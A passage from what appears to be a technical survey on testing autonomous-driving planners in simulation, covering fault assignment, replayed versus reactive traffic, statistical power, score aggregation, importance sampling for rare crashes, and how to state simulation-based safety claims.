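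Other simulators hold the ego at fault in more cases. Under *AETHER*'s rule, the ego is at fault unless it was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. In AlpaSim, the simulator used in *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026), the ego is at fault in any collision at its front or side. If another car swerves into an ego that is keeping to its lane on an ordinary road, the ego is at fault under both of these rules but not under those of nuPlan and BehaviorBench. At-fault rates from different simulators are therefore not directly comparable.

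### Errors in assigning fault

The rules can also count a collision as the ego's fault when the ego could not have avoided it. In nuPlan, the planner receives only the road users that the recording car's sensors detected. If a parked van hid a stopped car from those sensors, the stopped car is missing from the simulation until the moment the recording car passed the van, and then it suddenly appears. Dauner and colleagues note that vehicles sometimes appear right in front of the ego in this way. To avoid a stationary car that appears 5 m ahead, an ego travelling at 10 m/s would have to brake at 10 m/s², which is about the most that tyres can manage. The rules still count a collision with that car as the ego's fault.

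Replaying recorded human drives gives a rough idea of how common such errors are. When Dauner and colleagues replayed the drives in their original traffic, the drives scored 99 out of 100 on the at-fault collision component. The real drives presumably contained almost no crashes, so most of the missing point probably comes from errors in the recorded boxes or in the rule. PDM-Hybrid, a strong planner, scored 98 on the same scenarios. The scores are rounded, but they suggest that a large part of a good planner's at-fault rate may be spurious.

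A change in the planner can also lower the at-fault collision rate while raising the total. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* reports both rates for policies tested on 10,000 random scenes with replayed traffic. Without human data, the policy collided in 2.7% of scenes and was at fault in 2.1%. With ten minutes of human data, the at-fault rate fell to 1.4%, but the total rose to 3.9%, because collisions that were not the policy's fault rose from 0.6% to 2.5%. The policy may have learned to wait for others, as people do, and then been hit by replayed cars. With 30 minutes of human data, the total was 2.0%, so both rates were lower than without any.

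### The same episodes with replayed and reactive traffic

The AETHER experiment shows how much of a collision count can come from replay. Li and colleagues tested four end-to-end planners on 55 reconstructed nuScenes scenes that they had not used to build the simulator's image-repair network. Each planner drove every scene three times, once from the recorded starting state and twice with small changes to its position, heading and speed. Each episode lasted up to 12 seconds. Four technical failures left 656 episodes that had run with both kinds of traffic.

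In the reactive mode, each recorded vehicle keeps to its recorded path and speed until the ego or another vehicle blocks it. It then brakes according to the IDM formula and afterwards catches up with its recorded schedule. These are the numbers of episodes with each kind of collision:

| Planner | At fault, replay | At fault, reactive | Not at fault, replay | Not at fault, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
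| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

Collisions that were not the ego's fault occurred in 30% of episodes with replayed traffic and 1% with reactive traffic. Of the not-at-fault collisions with replayed traffic, 98% were rear-end crashes, which happen when recorded cars don't slow down for an ego that drives more slowly than the human driver did.

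The ego could have provoked some of these collisions, as in the third example. Li and colleagues found that the ego had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the two seconds before the collision in only 6% of cases. Sudden braking was therefore rarely the cause, but this check would miss an ego that drives too slowly or stops without reason.

The fall from 195 to 9 doesn't show how many crashes human drivers would have avoided. AETHER's reactive cars respond within a quarter of a second and can brake at up to 9 m/s² in an emergency, so they would probably also have avoided the crash in the third example. Li and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested whether this traffic matches real driving.

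The paper's abstract also states that replay under-counts collisions caused by the ego, but the evidence for this is weaker. At-fault collisions rose from 113 with replay to 139 with reactive traffic. That is about four more per hundred episodes, with a 95% confidence interval from two fewer to ten more. The body of the paper more cautiously describes the change as not significant. All four planners had more at-fault collisions with reactive traffic, but they drove the same scenes, so their results are not independent.

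Even if the increase is real, it may not mean that reactive traffic exposes worse driving. An episode ends at its first collision, so replay crashes cut short some drives in which the ego might later have caused one. Excluding episodes with no-fault collisions, the at-fault rate was about 25% with replay and 21% with reactive traffic, so longer drives could explain the whole increase. The reactive mode also adds up to six cars when few vehicles are moving near the ego, which gives the ego more cars to hit.

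The planners ranked in the same order by score with both kinds of traffic, although the differences between neighbours were too small to be reliable. The fault rule probably helped keep the order the same, because the score doesn't penalize no-fault collisions, which changed most. Judged by total collisions, VAD would have looked safest with replayed traffic (70, against 78 to 82 for the others) and most dangerous with reactive traffic (46, against 29 to 40), though it had the most at-fault collisions with both.

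### Crashes that come from bad images

To judge whether bad images could have caused a crash, Li and colleagues measured how far the ego can stray from the recorded path before the planner's own object detector deteriorates. For a sideways distance $\delta$, they calculate

$$\rho(\delta) = \frac{\text{detection score at distance } \delta}{\text{detection score on the recorded path}}$$

and the limit is the largest distance up to which $\rho$ never drops below 0.9. VAD kept 96% of its detection score at 2 m and 88% at 3 m, so its limit is 2 m. UniAD's is 3 m. A simulation step counts as trusted if the ego is within that distance and its heading is within 10° of the recorded route. Li and colleagues attribute an at-fault crash to the planner only if it happens in a trusted step, and report the others separately.

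Over all episodes, with both kinds of traffic, 78% of steps were trusted. With reactive traffic, 64% of the 139 at-fault collisions happened in a trusted step. In the other 50 or so, the images may have caused the collision. For VAD, 51% of at-fault collisions happened in a trusted step. That is about 23 collisions, compared with about 25 for TransFuser, 22 for UniAD and 19 for GaussianFusion. VAD's total is therefore much larger mainly because of its collisions in untrusted steps.

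Both figures are needed, because dropping those crashes altogether would also remove the ones where the planner's own bad swerve took it out of the trusted region.

The check has other weaknesses. Its baseline is detection on images rendered along the recorded path, where UniAD already detects much less than on real images. It also covers only object detection, while a planner may depend on other information from the images, such as lane positions. UniAD's driving score was 0.52 when it started on the recorded path and 0.25 when it started 3 m to the side, though its detection got little worse over that range. Li and colleagues could not read out detections from TransFuser and GaussianFusion, so they used UniAD's limit for both.

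The moments before contact also matter, because a planner may misread a poor image, steer back into the trusted region and crash there a second later. Anyone looking only at the moment of contact would blame the planner for that crash.

### What changes a collision outcome

Li and colleagues also changed one part of the simulator at a time on 20 of the scenes and counted the episodes that switched between collision and no collision. Repeating the test with nothing changed switched 5% of outcomes for UniAD and 6% for TransFuser, which is the random variation between runs. Turning off the network that repairs the rendered images switched 10% and 15%, respectively. A coarser road surface switched 3% and 2%, no more than chance.

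Replacing all the recorded vehicles with three IDM cars had the largest effect. It flipped 52% of outcomes for UniAD and 45% for TransFuser, and raised UniAD's score from 0.44 to 0.59. AETHER's normal traffic already uses the IDM formula for braking, so having fewer cars on the road may explain most of the higher score. A fairer comparison would keep the number of cars and their starting positions the same and change only how they drive.

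### Score terms tied to the human recording

A planner can also lose points without doing anything wrong if the score compares it with the recorded driver. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a planner called W-SQP. Ten times a second, the planner searches for a three-second trajectory that breaks as few driving rules as possible, and it weights safety rules far above comfort.

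Researchers ran W-SQP in 150 Waymo scenarios with IDM traffic and checked 25 rules at every step. Two of the rules compare the ego with the recorded human drive. One requires the ego to stay within 2.4 m of where the human was at that moment, and the other requires it to stay within 4 m and keep roughly the same heading. A replay of the human drive satisfies both, however badly the human drove. A planner that drove along an empty two-lane road exactly as the human did, but in the other lane, 3.5 m away, would break the first rule at every step.

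If $c_r$ is the percentage of steps on which the planner doesn't break rule $r$, $h_r$ is the same for the human replay and $w_r$ is the rule's weight, the planner's total falls short of the human's by

$$\sum_{r\,\in\,\text{log}} w_r\,(100-c_r) \;+\; \sum_{r\,\notin\,\text{log}} w_r\,(h_r-c_r)$$

The first sum covers the two rules tied to the recording and can never be negative. The second covers everything else.

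W-SQP scored 10.1 points below the human replay on the two rules tied to the recording, 0.04 points below on the 16 other safety and traffic rules, and 0.75 points below on the remaining seven, most of which concern smoothness. With all 25 rules weighted equally, the overall gap was 1.04 points, and the two rules tied to the recording account for 78% of it. Counting a difference of more than half a point as a win or a loss, W-SQP lost to the human replay in 44 scenarios and won in 32. On the 16 safety and traffic rules alone, it lost in 30 and won in 34.

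Hajieghrary and colleagues conclude that W-SQP drives differently from the human but not worse, which is a little generous. In the average of −0.04, gains such as a larger following distance make up for real losses, including 2.9 points for driving onto surfaces that cars shouldn't cross and 2.3 for speeding. The three largest losses come from the scenarios where W-SQP strayed furthest from the recording, and they vanish in the half where it strayed least. In these tests, then, distance from the recording was a good guide to where to look for bad driving, though it isn't evidence of bad driving in itself.

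nuPlan has no rule against driving in a different lane, but its progress term compares the ego's distance with the human's. Dauner and colleagues point out that the human drivers often broke the speed limit, which makes a perfect score practically impossible. If the human averaged 12 m/s where the limit is 11 m/s, a law-abiding planner covers at most 92% of the distance and loses about 2.6 points out of 100.

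This complicates comparisons between traffic policies. The lower progress that Hagedorn and colleagues found with SMART traffic does not necessarily mean that the ego drove worse, because an ego stuck behind a slow SMART car loses points even if it could not have gone faster. Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest that effects like this partly explain the score changes found by Hagedorn and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues, but they used only IDM traffic and so did not test this.

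Covering less distance cannot be the whole explanation. Hagedorn and colleagues' replayed human drive covers the human's distance by definition, whatever the traffic does, but it still lost 4 points on Val14, most likely because of collisions and near misses.

To separate the two effects, a tester can score the same episodes with and without the terms tied to the recording, which requires no new simulation. If a planner's score drops from 80 to 74 when the traffic changes, but only from 85 to 84 without the progress term, most of the drop came from progress. The tester can then check whether the planner was too timid on a clear road or was held up by traffic. Removing the progress term permanently would reward planners that barely move, so it is better to measure progress against what is achievable in the same traffic, such as the distance a reference planner covers.

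### A checklist for reviewing a failure

1. Run the episode again with the same settings. If the outcome changes, note how often.
2. Record both speeds, the point of contact and the lanes the ego occupied. Keep the type of collision as well as the verdict, so that another fault rule can be applied later.
3. Check that the other road user was really there. Look for boxes that overlap from the start and for vehicles that appear suddenly in front of the ego.
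4. Watch at least the last five seconds. If the ego braked, stopped or cut in without a reason, mark the crash as provoked, even if the rule clears the ego.
5. At junctions, check the signals and the right of way, because the fault rules don't.
6. If the other car came from a recording, repeat the episode with that car able to brake after a delay of about a second. If the crash disappears, replay probably caused it. If it remains, look again at what the ego did.
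7. If the planner uses rendered images, check whether they were reliable during the seconds before the crash as well as at contact, and whether the planner detected the object it hit.
8. If the failure is a low score without a crash, recalculate it without the terms tied to the human recording.
9. Assign the failure to the planner, the traffic, the rendering or the score. If the evidence doesn't settle it, list it as unresolved and keep it in the total.

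## Planning the number of runs and combining the results

A planner that causes 40 collisions in 1,000 scenarios could easily cause 30 or 50 in another 1,000 of the same kind, so a tester comparing two planners has to know how large a difference chance alone could produce. The tester also has to combine results from several kinds of traffic, and the method used can determine which planner the tester chooses.

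### Four sources of variation

The scenarios are a sample, and another sample might be easier or harder. The simulator may give different results when it runs the same scenario twice. Training the same planner again from a different random seed produces a different network. Finally, the tester could have chosen other traffic policies. Suppose the tester runs $N$ scenarios $R$ times each, with $K$ training seeds and $J$ traffic policies. Ignoring interactions, the variance of the average score is roughly

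$$\text{Var}(\bar S) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{scenario}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NRKJ} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{traffic}}}{J}$$

Increasing $N$ shrinks the first two terms but doesn't change the other two. With IDM traffic on BehaviorBench's Random1k, PDM scored either zero or about 94 in each scenario, which gives its average a standard error of about 1.4 points. Running 100,000 scenarios with IDM traffic alone would reduce that error to 0.14, which would make the average for IDM traffic very precise. But PDM's scores with the eight traffic policies have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, and nearly all of that would remain.

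The traffic term is only a rough guide, because nobody drew the eight policies at random from a population of drivers.

Training seeds can matter just as much. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports repeated training runs of one driving policy in the MetaDrive simulator, with each trained network tested on 50 episodes. In the hardest setting, the networks' catastrophic failure rates ranged from 0% to 48%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Sampling 50 episodes can account for a standard deviation of at most about 7 points, so most of the spread came from training.

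Distelzweig and colleagues trained PPO three times and report a standard deviation of 1.55 points with IDM traffic on Random1k. Three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation well, because the 95% interval for its true value extends from about half the reported figure to six times it.

### Measuring run-to-run noise

A tester can measure the simulator's own randomness before comparing anything, by running about 50 scenarios twice with identical settings. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two scores in scenario $i$, the standard deviation of a single run is

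$$\hat\sigma_{\text{run}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}$$

*VLG-Drive* (2026), which presents an end-to-end planner, includes a check of this kind in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructed scenes. The score of a single episode varied with a standard deviation of 12 points out of 100, or 16 points on a different model of graphics card. The average over 54 repeated scenarios moved by only 0.4 points, because the increases and decreases mostly cancelled out. Tiny differences in the graphics card's arithmetic had shifted the first plan by a few centimetres, and the closed loop amplified this shift.

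The simulator itself can also introduce noise. Bulat and colleagues found that repeated CARLA runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics engine diverged. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Motion Control* describes a simulator whose results varied over 30 identical runs even without sensor noise, partly because its programs were not synchronized.

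If a simulator runs many copies of a scene in parallel, the tester should put the same scenario in several parallel slots, as well as rerunning the whole batch. *GPUSimBench* (2026) found that in two robot simulators, Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, repeating the whole batch gave the same overall result even though the parallel copies within a batch diverged.

Once the run-to-run noise is known, running new scenarios is usually a better use of time than repeating old ones. Running 1,000 scenarios once each averages out this noise as well as running 100 scenarios ten times each, and it averages out differences between scenarios better. Repeats are still necessary for judging an individual failure, or when few scenarios are available.

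### Comparing planners on the same scenarios

When two planners drive the same scenarios, a hard scene tends to hurt both, so much of the scenario variation cancels in the difference between their scores. Suppose planner A fails in 40 of 1,000 scenarios and planner B in 60:

| | Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Chance of a split this uneven if A and B are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
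| Failures overlap a lot | 30 | 10 | 30 | 0.2% |
| Failures barely overlap | 2 | 38 | 58 | about 5% |

McNemar's test, the standard method for such data, uses only the scenarios in which one planner failed and the other didn't. If A and B were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that failed. Each planner's failure rate is the same in both rows, but the evidence that A is better is much stronger in the first. Testers therefore need to save the outcome of every episode as well as the averages.

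Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent, so analysts often use a cluster bootstrap. This method draws whole scenarios at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result, repeating both steps thousands of times to see how much the result varies. Li and colleagues kept all runs of a scene together when resampling because their 656 pairs of episodes came from only 55 scenes.

A large effect can be clear from few scenarios. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) reports four runs of each of 82 scenarios in which the car ahead brakes hard. A planner called Flow Planner failed in 57% of these runs, compared with 14% for the original scenes. The 95% interval for the increase was 32 to 52 percentage points.

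Comparing two planners separately in eight kinds of traffic takes eight tests, which raises the chance of finding at least one false difference. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) uses the Holm correction to account for this. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/8, or 0.00625, the next smallest below 0.05/7, and so on until one misses its threshold.

### How many episodes are enough

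Suppose a planner completes 1,000 independent episodes with no collision. If its true collision rate is $p$ per episode, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting that to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

A planner that completes 1,000 episodes without a collision may still collide in up to about 0.3% of episodes. After $n$ clean episodes, this limit is approximately $3/n$. Lowering it to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean episodes, or a little over six days on one processor core at BehaviorBench's speed. A single collision in 1,000 episodes raises the limit to about 0.47%.

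The limit applies only to the pair of ego and traffic policies tested and to the distribution the scenarios came from. PPO caused far more collisions with replayed traffic than among its own copies, so a good result in one kind of traffic doesn't show that a policy will do well in another. The limit also holds only if the episodes are independent. Running 100 scenarios ten times each in a deterministic simulator gives only 100 separate results, so the limit is about 3%.

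Telling two failure rates apart takes more episodes than many benchmarks have. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 4% and 6%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each planner needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.04\times0.96+0.06\times0.94)}{(0.06-0.04)^2} \approx 1{,}860$$

episodes on separate samples of scenarios. With 1,000 each, the chance of detecting the difference is only a little better than even. If both planners drive the same scenarios and their failures overlap as in the first row of the table above, about 780 scenarios are enough. If the failures overlap no more than chance would predict, pairing saves nothing.

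Differences in rare failures are even harder to detect. In an open-loop test in *MOVER* (2026), one planner's plans led to 18 collisions in 15,357 checks and another's to 29. The first count is 38% lower, but the p-value for the difference is 0.14, and even that is too low because many of the checks came from the same scenes.

### The averaging rule can pick the winner

PDM and PPO are so close on Random1k that the rule for combining the traffic columns decides which is better:

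| Rule | PDM | PPO | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all eight traffic policies | 57.15 | 56.76 | PDM by 0.4 |
| Mean without PPO traffic | 55.73 | 55.63 | PDM by 0.1 |
| Mean of five families, with the conditioned network counted once | 60.20 | 57.66 | PDM by 2.5 |
| Worst traffic policy (cautious for both) | 47.66 | 52.31 | PPO by 4.7 |
| Number of traffic policies won | 4 | 4 | Tie |

The choice of rule doesn't always change which policy comes first. The PDM+PPO hybrid beats both planners in all eight columns, so it comes first under every rule in the table.

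Weights taken from real traffic would be the natural choice for estimating average performance. With only IDM and aggressive traffic, PDM leads by 5.80 points in the first and trails by 2.60 in the second. If $w$ is the share of aggressive traffic, PDM's lead is

$$5.80(1-w)-2.60w = 5.80-8.40w$$

and PPO wins once $w$ exceeds about 69%. This threshold is imprecise. If PDM's lead were one point lower in both kinds of traffic, the threshold would be 57%, and if it were one point higher, 81%.

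The right $w$ is hard to find because $w$ is the share of scenarios in which every other car drives aggressively, whereas real streets mix a few aggressive drivers with many ordinary ones. A tester could measure how often recorded drivers tailgate or cut in and build scenes with the same mixture, but the proportions will vary by city and time of day. Realism scores can't replace these measurements, because a kind of driver can be realistic but rare. When the weights are uncertain, publishing the threshold is more useful than publishing a single weighted average.

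Worst-case reporting avoids weights but depends on which traffic policies are in the test. Adding a policy can lower a planner's worst score but never raise it. Random error also lowers the worst measured score. If a planner had the same true score in eight columns, each with an independent standard error of 1.4 points, its lowest measured score would be about 2 points too low on average. On Random1k, worst-case reporting also makes the result depend entirely on cautious traffic, which strays further from the recorded trajectories than the other traffic policies do (10.9 m on average, compared with 3.6 to 6.8 m). A tester should name the traffic policy behind the worst score and check that its behaviour is plausible.

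### Similar policies and Nash averaging

A plain mean over BehaviorBench's eight columns counts the conditioned network four times, once each for its aggressive, normal, cautious and mixture settings. The mixture setting adds particularly little information, because on Random1k every planner's score with it is within 1.3 points of that planner's average over the other three.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed Nash averaging as an automatic remedy. Applied to driving, it uses a game in which one player chooses a mix of planners to maximize the score and the other chooses a mix of traffic to minimize it. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its mix. Each planner's rating is its average score, weighted by the equilibrium traffic mix.

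The main advantage of Nash averaging is that exact copies of an agent don't distort the result. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three agents that beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, so all three have equal ratings. If a copy of the third agent is added, a plain average rates the second agent highest because it beats both copies. Nash averaging splits the third agent's weight between the two copies and still rates all the agents equally.

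The method works less well on BehaviorBench's scores. On Random1k, every planner does worst in cautious traffic, so the equilibrium puts all the weight there and none on the other seven columns. On Interactive1k, it puts 94% on cautious traffic and 6% on log replay. PPO and the hybrid then tie at 39.9, although the hybrid's plain average is almost nine points higher. Removing the hybrid from the comparison changes the weights to 96% log replay and 4% cautious traffic.

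Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) identify both problems in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*: Nash averaging can discard most of the tests, and its results can depend heavily on which agents take part. Nash averaging also needs scores that are comparable between tests. Balduzzi and colleagues rescaled each Atari game's scores to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling the Random1k columns this way would give the hybrid a score of 1 in all of them, so every set of traffic weights would be an equilibrium.

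Lanctot and colleagues suggest voting instead. The planners are ranked under each traffic policy, and a voting rule combines the rankings, so scores from different policies need not be comparable and the tester can choose the weights. Some of these rules limit the effect of adding copies of a planner, but Lanctot and colleagues deliberately leave it to the tester to handle copies of a test. Four settings of one network would therefore still count as four votes. For a grid of eight columns, the tester can group related policies by hand, average within each group and then combine the groups.

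### Spending a limited budget

A coarse grid shows where more runs would help. Five planners, eight traffic policies and 100 scenarios make 4,000 episodes, which take about two hours on one processor core in BehaviorBench. PDM's standard error would then be about 4.4 points. That is small enough to distinguish the hybrid from SMART, which it beats by 22 points on average, but not PDM from PPO.

The tester can then add scenarios where the planners' ranking appears to reverse. Suppose the difference between PDM and PPO in a single scenario has a standard deviation of 45 points, which is plausible when PDM scores either about 94 or zero. Detecting PDM's 5.8-point lead with IDM traffic would then take about 470 scenarios, and detecting PPO's 2.6-point lead with aggressive traffic would take about 2,350. The second stage should use new scenarios, because some of the reversals found in the first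 stage will be due to chance. For a learned planner, the tester should also use part of the budget to retrain it.

Cells with few failures also need extra runs. Estimating a failure rate to within about 30% of its true value takes roughly 43 failures, or about 4,300 scenarios if 1% of them fail.

Checking the results after every batch and stopping as soon as the difference looks significant makes false positives more likely. With ten checks at the usual 5% level, two equally good planners would appear different about 19% of the time. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a sequential test that allows such checks without raising the false positive rate. In a comparison of robot policies on several tasks, it saved more than 160 simulated runs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to scores that are not simply pass or fail.

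Each run takes longer in a sensor-level simulator. In AETHER, a 12-second episode with the planner UniAD takes about two minutes on one graphics card, so 1,000 episodes take about a day and a half. To save time, a tester can train a faster model to predict the outcome and use the full simulator only when the prediction is too uncertain to tell whether the planner passes. *SimFusion* (2026) uses this method as a baseline. A tester who wants a failure rate should still run a random sample of the predicted passes in the full simulator, because the faster model may have missed some failures. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024) takes a related approach, picking the runs that should most reduce the uncertainty in the overall failure rate. These are mostly common scenarios in which the outcome is hard to predict.

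### Importance sampling for rare crashes

Plain sampling becomes impractical when crashes are very rare. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives the example of an event with a probability of 0.001. Estimating that probability to within a relative error of 1% takes about ten million samples.

Importance sampling draws dangerous scenarios more often than they really occur and then corrects for having done so. If scenario $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in normal traffic and $q(x)$ in the test, the estimated crash rate is

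$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{crash}\mid x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q$$

Suppose very close cut-ins make up one in 10,000 scenarios and the planner crashes in 10% of them, so the crash rate is one in 100,000. If the tester makes half of the test scenarios close cut-ins, each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A test of 2,000 runs will contain about 100 crashes, and the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002/2,000, which is again one in 100,000. The relative error is about 10%, and plain sampling would need about ten million runs to match that.

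*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) explains that the ideal $q$ contains only scenarios in which the planner crashes. Testers don't know those scenarios in advance, so they usually build $q$ with a simpler driving model that they hope will fail in the same ones as the real ego.

If the stand-in fails in different scenarios from the planner, a single estimate can be badly wrong, even though the estimates are correct on average. Suppose the planner in the example also crashes in 1% of a certain kind of merge, which makes up one in 1,000 scenarios. The true crash rate is then two in 100,000. The stand-in handles these merges well, so they occur only once in 100,000 runs drawn from $q$, and each has a weight of 0.001/0.00001 = 100. Almost every test of 2,000 runs will miss these crashes and give an estimate of half the true rate. About one test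 in 5,000 will include one, and that single crash will add 100/2,000, or 5%, to the estimated crash rate.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) shows the problem in a case where the stand-in drove more conservatively than the tested vehicle. The estimated crash rate did not converge to the true rate, probably because the test left out scenarios that were dangerous for the tested vehicle. Combining several stand-ins with equal weights gave the right rate for all three vehicles in the study, although a test tailored to each vehicle could be more efficient.

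At a minimum, $q$ must give a nonzero probability to every scenario in which the planner could crash. A simple safeguard is to draw a tenth of the scenarios from normal traffic, which keeps every weight at or below 10, so a single crash can't add 100/2,000 to the estimate. Crashes that the stand-in misses will still be rare in the test.

To estimate the crash rate with a second traffic policy, running new episodes with that policy is usually better than reweighting episodes from the first. In closed loop, an episode's weight is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at each step, multiplied over all the steps. If the second policy were 10% more likely than the first to make each of 150 moves, the episode's weight would be $1.1^{150}$, or about 1.6 million, and a few such episodes would dominate the estimate.

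## What a safety claim based on simulation can say

Suppose a company runs its planner, Heron, through 3,000 scenarios with three traffic policies and announces: "Heron is safe. In 9,000 simulated drives, it caused a collision in only 0.6%." The arithmetic is correct, but nobody outside the company could check the figure or tell where it applies. The same tests support a longer and stronger claim:

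> Heron version 4.2 drove 3,000 scenarios once with each of three traffic policies. The scenarios were a random sample of daytime recordings from two cities. Under BehaviorBench's fault rule, Heron caused a collision in 0.20% of scenarios with IDM traffic (95% interval 0.07–0.43%), 0.50% with SMART traffic (0.28–0.82%) and 1.10% with aggressive self-play traffic (0.76–1.54%). Heron trained with IDM traffic but not with the other two. The tests did not cover rain, darkness, hidden road users or streets with more than one Heron car.

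The 0.6% is the average of the three rates, so it would apply to a city only if the three kinds of traffic were equally common there. Of the 54 collisions it includes, 33 happened in aggressive traffic. The longer claim also shows that Heron had its lowest rate, 0.20%, with the traffic it trained with, which is a reason to trust that rate least.

The version number matters because the company may retrain Heron next month, and the new network could fail in different scenes. The fault rule matters because Heron could be found at fault for more of the collisions under a different rule. A full report would also give the total number of collisions.

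### Why one traffic policy is not enough

The case for testing with several traffic policies has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Real traffic is a mixture of many kinds of driver, and nobody knows the whole mixture.
2. How often a planner fails depends on which drivers it meets.
3. Therefore a low failure rate with one traffic policy does not put a useful limit on the failure rate in real traffic.

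The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is empirical, and how strongly it holds depends on the planner. In BehaviorBench, changing the traffic altered PPO's collision rate far more than PDM's.

A simple bound shows how much the conclusion depends on the unknown part of the mixture. Let $w$ be the share of real encounters that the test traffic represents well, $F_{\text{test}}$ the failure rate in the test and $F_{\text{rest}}$ the rate in all other encounters. Then

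$$F_{\text{road}} = w\,F_{\text{test}} + (1-w)\,F_{\text{rest}}$$

Without any information about it, $F_{\text{rest}}$ could be anything from 0 to 1. If IDM traffic represented 99% of encounters, which is a generous assumption, Heron's 0.20% would be compatible with a road rate between about 0.2% and 1.2%. Running more IDM episodes would barely help, because even zero failures with IDM, with no sampling error, would only lower the upper limit to 1%.

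A second traffic policy can lower the ceiling even if the planner does badly with it. Suppose the new policy represents four-fifths of the remaining 1%, and Heron fails in 5% of those encounters. The ceiling becomes

$$0.99\times0.2\% + 0.008\times5\% + 0.002\times100\% \approx 0.44\%$$

The calculation assumes that the tester knows how common each kind of encounter is and that a planner fails equally often in simulated and real encounters of the same kind. Adding traffic policies reduces the share of traffic the tester knows nothing about, but it doesn't show that either assumption is true.

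### Three objections

A single traffic model could in principle be enough if it contained every kind of driver in the right proportions. To show that it had such a model, a company would have to use it to predict the failure rates of several planners on real roads, including planners that were not used to tune it. A good realism score is much weaker evidence, because two realistic traffic models can rank the same planners differently, as SMART and Peng and colleagues' diffusion traffic did.

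Another objection is that artificial drivers cause failures that don't matter. A planner that gets stuck behind a car that never enters an empty junction may still drive well among people. We can settle this by searching recordings for encounters with similar gaps, speeds and braking. If cut-ins like those of the aggressive cars occur once every 500 km, the estimate should include the failures they cause, weighted by that frequency. If none occur in a million kilometres, the zero-failure bound still allows about three such cut-ins per million kilometres, so the failures should be listed separately from the headline rate.

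Rankings sometimes stay the same when the traffic policy changes, as they did in AETHER's comparison of replayed and reactive cars. A stable ranking may be enough for a developer who only has to choose between two planners. The evidence should then show the same planner ahead under several unrelated traffic policies, with an interval for its lead that excludes zero under each. But even when the ranking is stable, the safer planner can still be too dangerous to release.

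### Good scores with late predictions

One argument for relying on one kind of traffic is that a planner that scores well has presumably learned to anticipate other drivers, and that this skill should carry over to other traffic. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked for this skill inside the networks. They trained an imitation policy and a PPO policy on Waymo scenes and examined SMART. On unseen scenes, the PPO policy covered 99% of the distance to its goal on average.

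The main tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input. It predicts which cell of an 8 × 8 grid around the ego another car will occupy one to four seconds later. If it is more accurate than a classifier trained on the network's raw inputs, the network has computed something useful about where that car is heading.

With the imitation policy, the probe's signal near the ego was weak and spread out four, three and two seconds before a collision, and became concentrated only in the last second. The pattern was similar with the PPO policy, though there were far fewer collisions to analyse. An ego closing at 15 m/s on a stopped car is 15 m away one second before contact, and it needs 14 m to stop even if it brakes at 8 m/s² immediately.

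This analysis covers only encounters that ended in a crash. The signal might also come late in equally close encounters that didn't end in a crash, so comparing the two would be more informative. Each grid cell is 12.5 m wide, so the probe could miss a smaller but important change in another car's predicted path.

Jeon and colleagues also removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 scenes. With no other vehicles left, both policies went off the road more often and made less progress, although an empty road ought to be easier. The policies had probably learned to use other cars as a cue for where to drive, since Waymo scenes usually contain several vehicles. The effect shrank with more training data. Streets are often empty at four in the morning, and a test with no traffic is easy to add to the grid.

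In a final experiment, the researchers altered the activations so that the probe predicted a different position for another car, then used a second probe to decode the ego's plan. The plan changed in 113 of 181 cases across the three networks, so predictions influence plans. Correcting a wrong prediction often produced a more sensible plan, but only 34 of the cases tested such a correction, and the researchers never had the networks drive the altered plans.

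### Harm to traffic behind the ego

A planner can also disrupt the traffic around it in ways that its own score doesn't measure. For example, if the ego brakes a little too hard for a pedestrian, the car behind brakes harder, and a car ten back stops. *Ego2Flow* (Dong, Shen et al., 2026) measures this effect in 48 traffic scenarios on six CARLA maps modelled on real American streets. The scenarios include steady traffic, bottlenecks, and a lead car that suddenly slows down.

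Each policy drives either every car or about 30% of them, with CARLA's BasicAgent, a simple rule-based driver, controlling the rest. The score covers everyone, including cars still waiting to enter the road. For the scenarios with a sudden slowdown, it includes

$$G = \frac{\text{largest speed loss among the followers}}{\text{speed loss of the lead car}}$$

which becomes a score of $1/(1+G)$. A score of 0.5 means that the worst-affected follower lost as much speed as the leader, and a lower score means that the disturbance grew. These are the averages over both settings:

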